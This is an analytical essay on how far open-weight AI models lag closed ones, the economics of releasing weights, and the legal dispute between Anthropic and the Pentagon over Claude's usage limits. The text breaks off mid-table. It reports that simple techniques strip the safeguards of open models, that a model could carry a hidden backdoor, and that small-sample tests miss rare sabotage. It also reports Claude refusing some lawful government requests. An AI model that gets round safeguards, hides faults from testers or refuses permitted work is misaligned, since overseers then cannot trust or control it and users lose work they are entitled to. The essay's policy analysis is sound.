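*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures open models' lag behind closed ones in days. It takes an open model's score on the Progress Index, a scale the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

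The figure of "about three months" therefore applies to one date, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, then drops. It also depends on the starting point. The lag was only 52 days measured from 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service. When their weights were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

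This method probably understates the gap. Closed models improve in jumps, and when an open model's score falls between those of two closed models, the calculation matches it with the later, better one. Raschka points out that developers may also have had models of that quality for some time before releasing them.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a special version of Epoch's index. The best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a somewhat shorter lag in July, using two kinds of test described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 separate tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months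 before it. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a much longer lag on benchmarks with secret questions than on public ones.

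| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
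| Public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | 8 to 10 months |

Amazon (2026) reported results showing the same pattern when it published its own open-weight model, Ergo. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 71.3 percent. On coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company keeps out of training data, Kimi solved 58.6 percent and Opus 85.3 percent. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but it was launching a competitor to Claude at the time and had little reason to make Opus look good. For buyers with unusual work, open models are probably more than three months behind.

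It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1, but by Raschka's method R1 was further behind than Llama 3.1 or Kimi K3. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that the lag had stayed broadly the same since July. Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months later.

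### What a three-month lag does to investment

Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on a model and then earns $500 million a month from it after running costs. It needs six months to recover the money. If followers offer an equally good model after three months, the developer has recovered $1.5 billion and has to earn the rest from customers who now have a cheap alternative.

| Followers arrive after | Recovered by then | Needed in each later month, if the model sells for a year |
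|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $1.0 billion | $200 million |
| 3 months | $1.5 billion | $167 million |
| 4 months | $2.0 billion | $125 million |
| 6 months | $3.0 billion | Nothing |

With a three-month lag, the developer still breaks even if it keeps a third of its monthly income for the other nine months. If it loses every customer as soon as followers arrive, it is $1.5 billion short, and investors who expect this will refuse to fund any model that costs more than $1.5 billion. If the model sells for only six months in total, the developer must earn the full $500 million every month to break even, so it cannot lose any income to followers.

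The developer could respond by releasing smaller improvements more often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, by Raschka's dates, so a follower that catches up with one version may find a better one already on sale. For this to be profitable in the example, each new version has to cost no more than it earns in three months. A developer could also sell products that customers find hard to switch away from, or keep its best model for its own research, where no outsider can distil it.

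The time a developer has to recover the $3 billion depends on how far open models lag in the work its customers pay for. A developer whose customers mainly want the best cybersecurity model has six or seven months before an open model catches up, which is enough to recover the whole sum. A developer that sells routine coding help may have less than three months.

Followers also lose if the leaders cut their spending, because that leaves them less to copy. A Chinese company that wanted to go beyond the frontier would have to pay for the failed experiments itself and, like the current leaders, find a way to recover the cost.

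### Why a company gives its weights away

Once a developer publishes its weights, any cloud company can sell access to the model without paying to train it. Competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, and the developer loses most of what it could have charged. Moonshot, for example, kept K3.1 Pro exclusive for only 12 days.

Giving the weights away can still be profitable if it raises sales of something else. If an open release costs a cloud company $200 million a year in lost fees but brings in $1 billion of extra computing business at a 30 percent margin, the company is $100 million better off. Amazon seems to have had this in mind when it released Ergo. Customers can download it free, but Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that it runs fastest on Amazon's own chips. A preview version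 on those chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 for Amazon's standard service.

Moonshot has no cloud business on that scale, so its reasons must be partly different. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send their data to a service in Beijing but will run a Chinese model on machines they control. Foreign hosts also supply their own processors, which helps a Chinese developer because China is short of them. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A popular free model can also attract engineers and investors, and it makes it harder for American developers to sell theirs.

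A company that is behind gives up the least revenue by releasing a model's weights, since it couldn't have charged much for the model anyway. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b within days of its flagship, GPT-5, which it kept closed. The open model scored 141 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Alibaba likewise publishes the weights of some Qwen models but sells others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. If Chinese developers reach the frontier, they may well stop releasing the weights of their best models, because they would then lose more revenue by doing so.

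### Have models become a commodity?

Grogan thinks that AI models have already become commodities, products so similar that buyers choose between them by price. Developers all train on much the same public text, so their data give them no lasting advantage, and their methods spread through published papers. Training costs have risen from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to an estimated $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025, while the improvement on standard tests has shrunk with each generation. OpenAI then used less computing to pre-train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, which Grogan takes as proof that a frontier model no longer needs a huge pre-training budget. On this view, the profits will go to companies that build applications on top of the models.

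Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A score that cannot exceed 100 percent has to rise more slowly near the top. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, GPT-3.5 scored about 70 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, a modest gain in points that cut the number of wrong answers by more than half. OpenAI moved effort from pre-training to later stages for GPT-5, but that does not show that the total cost fell.

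Customers have also kept paying for closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, four months after Grogan declared the era of foundation models over. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Closed models can keep most of the revenue even when open models handle most of the usage. Chinese models handled about 66 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026. If every one of those models cost a tenth as much per token as its American competitors, Chinese developers and their hosts would have taken only about 16 percent of the spending.

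Both sides can therefore be right, because models a few months old are nearly a commodity while the newest ones are not. The level of capability available as a near-commodity keeps rising, and it is now high enough for commercially important work. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, customers did little paid work with R1, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are good enough for it. Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated tasks, and describes the long-term question as more about economics than ability. The commodity argument will be much stronger if the number of jobs for which customers want the newest model stops growing.

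### Safeguards that users can remove

According to AISI, a closed developer can watch for suspicious requests, screen them with classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous content) and ban users. These protections all depend on controlling access to the model. The main protection that remains in an open-weight model is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily.

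Many open models have had few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked against protected Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but AISI's testers also encountered very little resistance in the open models they examined.

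Moonshot tried a different approach with K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and the practice environments, so that there would be less dangerous skill for a user to unlock. It then gave several models an in-house test in which they had to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

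| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. Moonshot succeeded by its own test, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's open model and the unfiltered one would have scored above it. The filtering also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

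This limits hacking capability only modestly, however. The released model solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, probably because general programming skill carries over to hacking. K3.1 Pro still matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot built both versions on the base of Kimi K3, whose weights are also public. Another group with enough computing power and expertise could therefore repeat the extra training without leaving anything out.

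How much harm follows is disputed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Software makers can reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner, but small projects with volunteer staff may find that difficult.

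In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that such an attack is only one step in a crime, since the attacker must still lure victims to a malicious website. Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic's restricted Mythos model had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable and more than a month of free access to it had brought little visible change. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. Lambert now admits to being nervous, but still expects faster attacks and expensive repairs rather than a disaster. A quiet month or two is weak evidence of safety because victims often discover break-ins late, but it does count against predictions of immediate catastrophe. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

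### No way to take a model back

A closed developer that discovers a dangerous ability can suspend the model, restrict it to approved customers or correct the fault. After an open release, nobody can do any of this to copies that people have already downloaded. Governments can still press Moonshot about its next model, but the company cannot recall the downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro.

Restrictions on a closed model therefore delay the spread of its abilities but don't prevent it. AISI treats the lag as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can repair software before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. A five-month head start is of little use, however, to a hospital or small ministry that takes a year to update its systems. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity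 agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer expect to restrict these abilities to trusted users.

Some people still cannot get the computing needed to run a large model. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Kimi K3 fill 2.8 terabytes, so a user needs at least 35 of Nvidia's H100 processors just to hold them in memory. But criminals can rent that much computing, and any state can buy it. Smaller models also improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that can run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

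Prices are falling too. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one attempt with Opus.

### Independence from American suppliers, dependence on Chinese ones

Open weights attract many governments because they are permanent. Grogan argues that a state which holds the weights controls the capability on its own terms, because no supplier can take it away by changing a policy or going bankrupt. AISI adds that data stay on the user's own machines and that the model changes only if the user changes it. A ministry in Jakarta or Nairobi that has copied Kimi to its own data centre can ignore a threat from Washington to cut off American models. This shifts some leverage from the United States to non-aligned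 states.

This independence covers only the model. The ministry still needs processors, which American companies mostly design and TSMC mostly makes, and it needs engineers to run the system. If it rents foreign computing instead of buying processors, it becomes dependent on the foreign provider.

A user of Chinese open-weight models also comes to depend on China for improvements. A downloaded model keeps working but soon falls behind newer ones. If its user receives no new version for a year, a model that was three months behind the frontier will be fifteen months behind. Beijing may restrict the supply of new versions. In October 2026 it proposed to ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and to restrict exports of tools that find software flaws automatically, according to Reuters reporting carried by InternetUA. Rules like these could lead Chinese developers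 to trim their open models further or hold some back.

A Chinese model may also have faults that its users cannot see. Access to the weights does not reveal why a model behaves as it does, and its training might have left political bias or, in the worst case, a deliberate weakness that appears only in rare situations. Running the model on an isolated network stops it from sending data to China but does not make its answers trustworthy. That risk matters more for an air-defence command than for a translation office. Customers who use Moonshot's own service take a larger risk, because their data pass through a company subject to Chinese law.

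### Measures against distillation, and Western open models

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, signed a White House memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the industry's complaints. The government promised to tell American developers what it knew about such campaigns, help them coordinate their defences and develop best practices with them. It also promised to explore ways to hold the companies behind the campaigns to account.

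Congress was considering stronger measures. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill, described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of the entities behind them, and would let the president impose sanctions.

Sharing information makes sense because accounts that look harmless to one developer may look suspicious once several compare their records. If distillation only supplements training, sharing cannot lengthen the followers' lag by much. Still, in the earlier example, holding followers off for four months instead of three gives the developer another $500 million. Stricter identity checks would also burden honest customers, especially in countries whose companies American developers find hard to verify.

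An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the memorandum as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress, especially with open models. American developers are also in an awkward position to complain about others learning from their output. OpenAI has told the British government that it could not train modern models without copyrighted material, and courts in several countries are still deciding whether such training is lawful. The fake accounts are easier to condemn because they broke the terms of service, whether or not training on the output was lawful.

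The other response is to compete. Gertz and Kilcrease want the US government to help researchers and companies build safe American open-weight models, because demand for open models is large and Chinese companies will otherwise meet it. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is the strongest American attempt so far. It solved 65.4 percent of the coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, more than any other open model that Amazon tested. Opus 5.5 solved about 85 percent, but at roughly ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

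Ergo does less well outside its speciality. Raschka puts it 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On a test of scientific work in a computer terminal, Ergo solved 21.3 percent of tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for Kimi and 67.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Europe's main entry, Large 4 from the French company Mistral, is weaker still in Amazon's comparison. It solved 39.4 percent of the tasks from Amazon's businesses and 3.1 percent of the scientific ones. A European ministry that wants a European model therefore has to accept lower quality. Ergo may suit the ministry better, and using it would not require trusting Washington, because the US government cannot withdraw the weights once the ministry has downloaded them, just as Beijing cannot withdraw Kimi. The United States therefore gives up the power to cut users off when it offers open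 weights to win them away from Chinese models.

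## The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic and the dispute over terms of use

A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model can ignore its developer's later objections. Claude, the Anthropic model that the US military used, is closed, and its terms ruled out two uses. In late 2025 the military asked Anthropic to lift both restrictions, and Anthropic refused. The government then labelled the company a national security risk, which Reuters described as unprecedented in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two federal courts have since reached opposite results.

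### How Claude became hard to replace

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. It obtained the models through Anthropic's partner companies. The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

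The same office made agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer, but Claude was still the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified cloud when the dispute began. A developer needs cleared staff, approved data centres and tests of each model before an analyst can use its product on secret material.

The agreement gave the Pentagon little commercial leverage over Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, about a third of one percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April 2026. Losing the contract would harm Anthropic much less than losing Claude would harm the Pentagon.

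### From negotiation to blacklisting

Anthropic had already relaxed its ordinary rules for the military. By January 2026, its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department asked for a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.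 On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the tension. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the use of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the episode created doubt about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to its technology's use in the operation.

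Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Hegseth also raised the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, as a way to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

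At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military from having "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 or 6 March (the courts give different dates) the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

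Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought the threats contradicted each other, because the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it. The contradiction partly results from dependence. Losing an essential supplier would do the most damage, so an official could reasonably see Anthropic as both essential and dangerous. The order that Anthropic keep supplying the military for six months is harder to reconcile with a fear that it would commit sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael also emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

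### Two laws with different tests

Hegseth used two laws that let officials exclude a technology supplier without the usual procedure for barring a government contractor. Anthropic (2026) challenged the two designations separately, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review actions under the newer law.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
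|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
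| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider class of government information technology |
| Advance notice to the supplier | None in the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Alternatives | Officials must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September |

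Lin found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the older law's definition. Congress had been worried about hidden attacks, such as counterfeit parts and malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was conducting the negotiations. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available but did not describe any that officials had considered. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, was dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision.

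In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for excluding Claude under the 2018 law. Anthropic trains its models not to do certain things, and this training had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority found that this counted as manipulating a product to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the court as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

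The comparison with the older law supports the majority's reading. In the later law, Congress wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert", so it probably meant that law to reach further. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson gave more weight to the rest of the list. She argued that "manipulate" means deliberate subversion by deception because it follows words such as "sabotage", and that the law was not meant to cover a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own discussions point to a different kind of threat.

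Henderson's reading has the practical advantage of limiting the law's reach. Almost every software company decides what its product will not do. If motive is irrelevant and a built-in refusal counts as denying a function, an official could find a supply-chain risk in a cloud service that blocks malware or a map that hides certain sites. The official would still have to show that exclusion is necessary for national security, but courts rarely second-guess that judgement. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this creates uncertainty for contractors.

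### Speech, notice and what remains in force

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny. The two courts disagree more sharply on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. In his memorandum, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

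Judge Lin considered the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the angry language in which both men announced them. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon supply chains, which is easier to connect with the contract term. Even so, Michael's memorandum supports Lin's finding, because it presents a public refusal as worse than a private one, although a private refusal would have given the Pentagon the same problem.

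The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin found no emergency that justified acting before hearing from Anthropic. A warning might have prevented a mistake, since Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to models running on Pentagon systems. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department needed to move quickly. Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March and answered them, but Hegseth refused to change his mind on 3 June, so the majority concluded that an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

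In April, the same three judges had already refused to suspend the exclusion. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Together, the rulings keep Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Civilian agencies may use it, and defence contractors may use it in work for other customers. Some contractors may find it too expensive to keep separate tools and staff rules for each kind of work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The narrower exclusion could therefore produce part of the boycott that Lin struck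 down.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and they do not show how often the court refused such requests.

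### Could Anthropic have stopped Claude in the middle of an operation?

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic gave the California court detailed evidence that it could not, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. Once a Claude model is running on Pentagon systems, it does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance was a contractual promise that the company had no technical means to enforce.

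The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model with requests that resemble real work, and the department decides whether to install it. But if a model fails once in every 10,000 relevant requests, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault, and a test of 10,000 has about a 37 percent chance. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the oral argument in May.

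Rao's point is sound, but it applies equally to GPT, Gemini and Grok. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier than comparable models and argued instead that it had lost trust in the company. Anthropic's open refusal is weak evidence that it would commit secret sabotage, because a company that planned to poison its models would have had good reason to sign the Pentagon's clause and keep quiet.

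The majority in Washington had a better argument about the refusals that Anthropic openly trains into Claude. A model trained to avoid mass surveillance might mistake a lawful intelligence task for it and refuse at a critical moment. Keeping an old, tested model would not solve this for long, since the Pentagon will want newer ones. The court's example of a refusal is less persuasive if it is the one that government lawyers repeatedly raised in California. In that case, Claude declined some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The sensible remedy for unwanted refusals is to specify what the military version must do and test whether it does so, which the Pentagon could require of every supplier.

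### What replacement takes

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended it on USAi, a shared AI service for federal agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access immediately. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Office workers who use a chatbot to summarize documents can often switch to another the same day.

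Work that depends on a particular model is harder to move to another. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, told teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, health department officials were told to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that nobody had a complete list of where the department relied on Claude.

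Contractors faced the same problem. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that companies had lost contracts and would have to re-engineer products for the Pentagon. Nobody had told the companies how to treat existing products partly made with Claude's help, and finding every piece of code a model helped write is harder than removing the model from a server.

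The 180-day limit looks short compared with the 18 months that Anthropic's security vetting took. A competitor that already had clearance could move faster, but the Pentagon would still need to connect the new model to existing software, repeat the tests and retrain users. If 20,000 people each needed ten hours to learn how the new model behaves and rewrite their standard instructions, the retraining would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, not counting any errors they made while learning.

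The 180 days ended in early September, but accounts differ on how far the removal had gone. Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. Neither account measures how much work users could no longer do, so it is impossible to tell whether Claude was hard to replace or just inconvenient to replace. Some agencies were meanwhile adopting Anthropic's newer Mythos model, so parts of the government still wanted the company's technology.

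### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns. xAI had already accepted all lawful uses for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's agreement allows all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI tied the agreement's limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, and within days it added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept control of its safety filters and runs the models on a cloud service. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to employees. Google reportedly agreed in April to allow use of its models for any lawful government purpose. Its contract states that the models are not intended for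 domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

A contract limit tied to existing Pentagon policy can be weak. The policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. A contract protects against such a change only if it ties the limit to the policy as it stood on a certain date. Anthropic's two restrictions would have applied whatever the law or policy allowed.

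OpenAI's terms also expose a weakness in the case against Anthropic. A developer that runs safety filters on its own service has more power to block a military request than Anthropic had over a model installed on Pentagon systems. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, that power could also count as a risk that someone will deny a product's function. Willingness to accept the Pentagon's clause, and perhaps the tone of the negotiations, separated the two companies in practice more than their technical ability to interfere did.

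### Control by a vendor, punishment by a state

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a fellow there, argues that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He reasons that officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters, and that a commander who uses software from ten suppliers cannot check ten sets of moral rules before acting.

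The best evidence for Thayer's concern is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders offered to allow exceptions to their two restrictions if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for each one. No military could accept that in an emergency. The offer was more flexible than an absolute ban, but it would have involved a company executive in decisions about the use of force.

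A fixed restriction is different, because the buyer knows about it before signing. A weight limit on a transport aircraft does not give the manufacturer command of the operations of the army that buys it. The buyer's freedom to refuse a restriction depends on the market. If only one acceptable model is available on classified systems, its developer can impose almost any condition. The Pentagon was close to that position in January, but by the end of February it had signed up two other developers.

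Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could have switched to another supplier and dropped Anthropic. Lin's order expressly allowed this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. But ending its own contract would not have kept Claude out of products the Pentagon buys from others, and the D.C. Circuit accepted a complete break with Anthropic as a way to avoid examining each contractor's use of Claude. This is a reasonable ground for excluding Claude from military work, but it does not explain why the government had to call the company a security threat, or why a manufacturer of army boots should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government admitted in the California case that no law authorized Hegseth's order against all commercial activity with Anthropic.

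Most of the pressure on Anthropic also came from that order. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times what it could have earned from the Pentagon agreement in a year. A company with $30 billion in annualized revenue could survive such a loss, but a smaller one might have to accept any term the government proposed.

Punishing a contractor can also make the military less safe. Anthropic was telling the Pentagon how its models fail and which jobs they could not do reliably, which a buyer needs to know. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicizing disputes. They may become more careful in private too, since the Pentagon also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor. Henderson warned that whichever company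 replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

### What several suppliers solve

Gertz and Kilcrease expected that if a few strong developers competed, a government could switch away from one that mistreated it. The Pentagon's experience mostly supports them, since within days it found other developers willing to accept its clause. But the same competition makes it hard for any developer to hold a government to limits on use.

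Suppose each developer has an 80 percent chance of insisting on a certain restriction, and each decides independently. The government gets use without that restriction if at least one developer does not insist on it. With n developers, the chance of that is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Approved developers | All insist on the restriction | At least one gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
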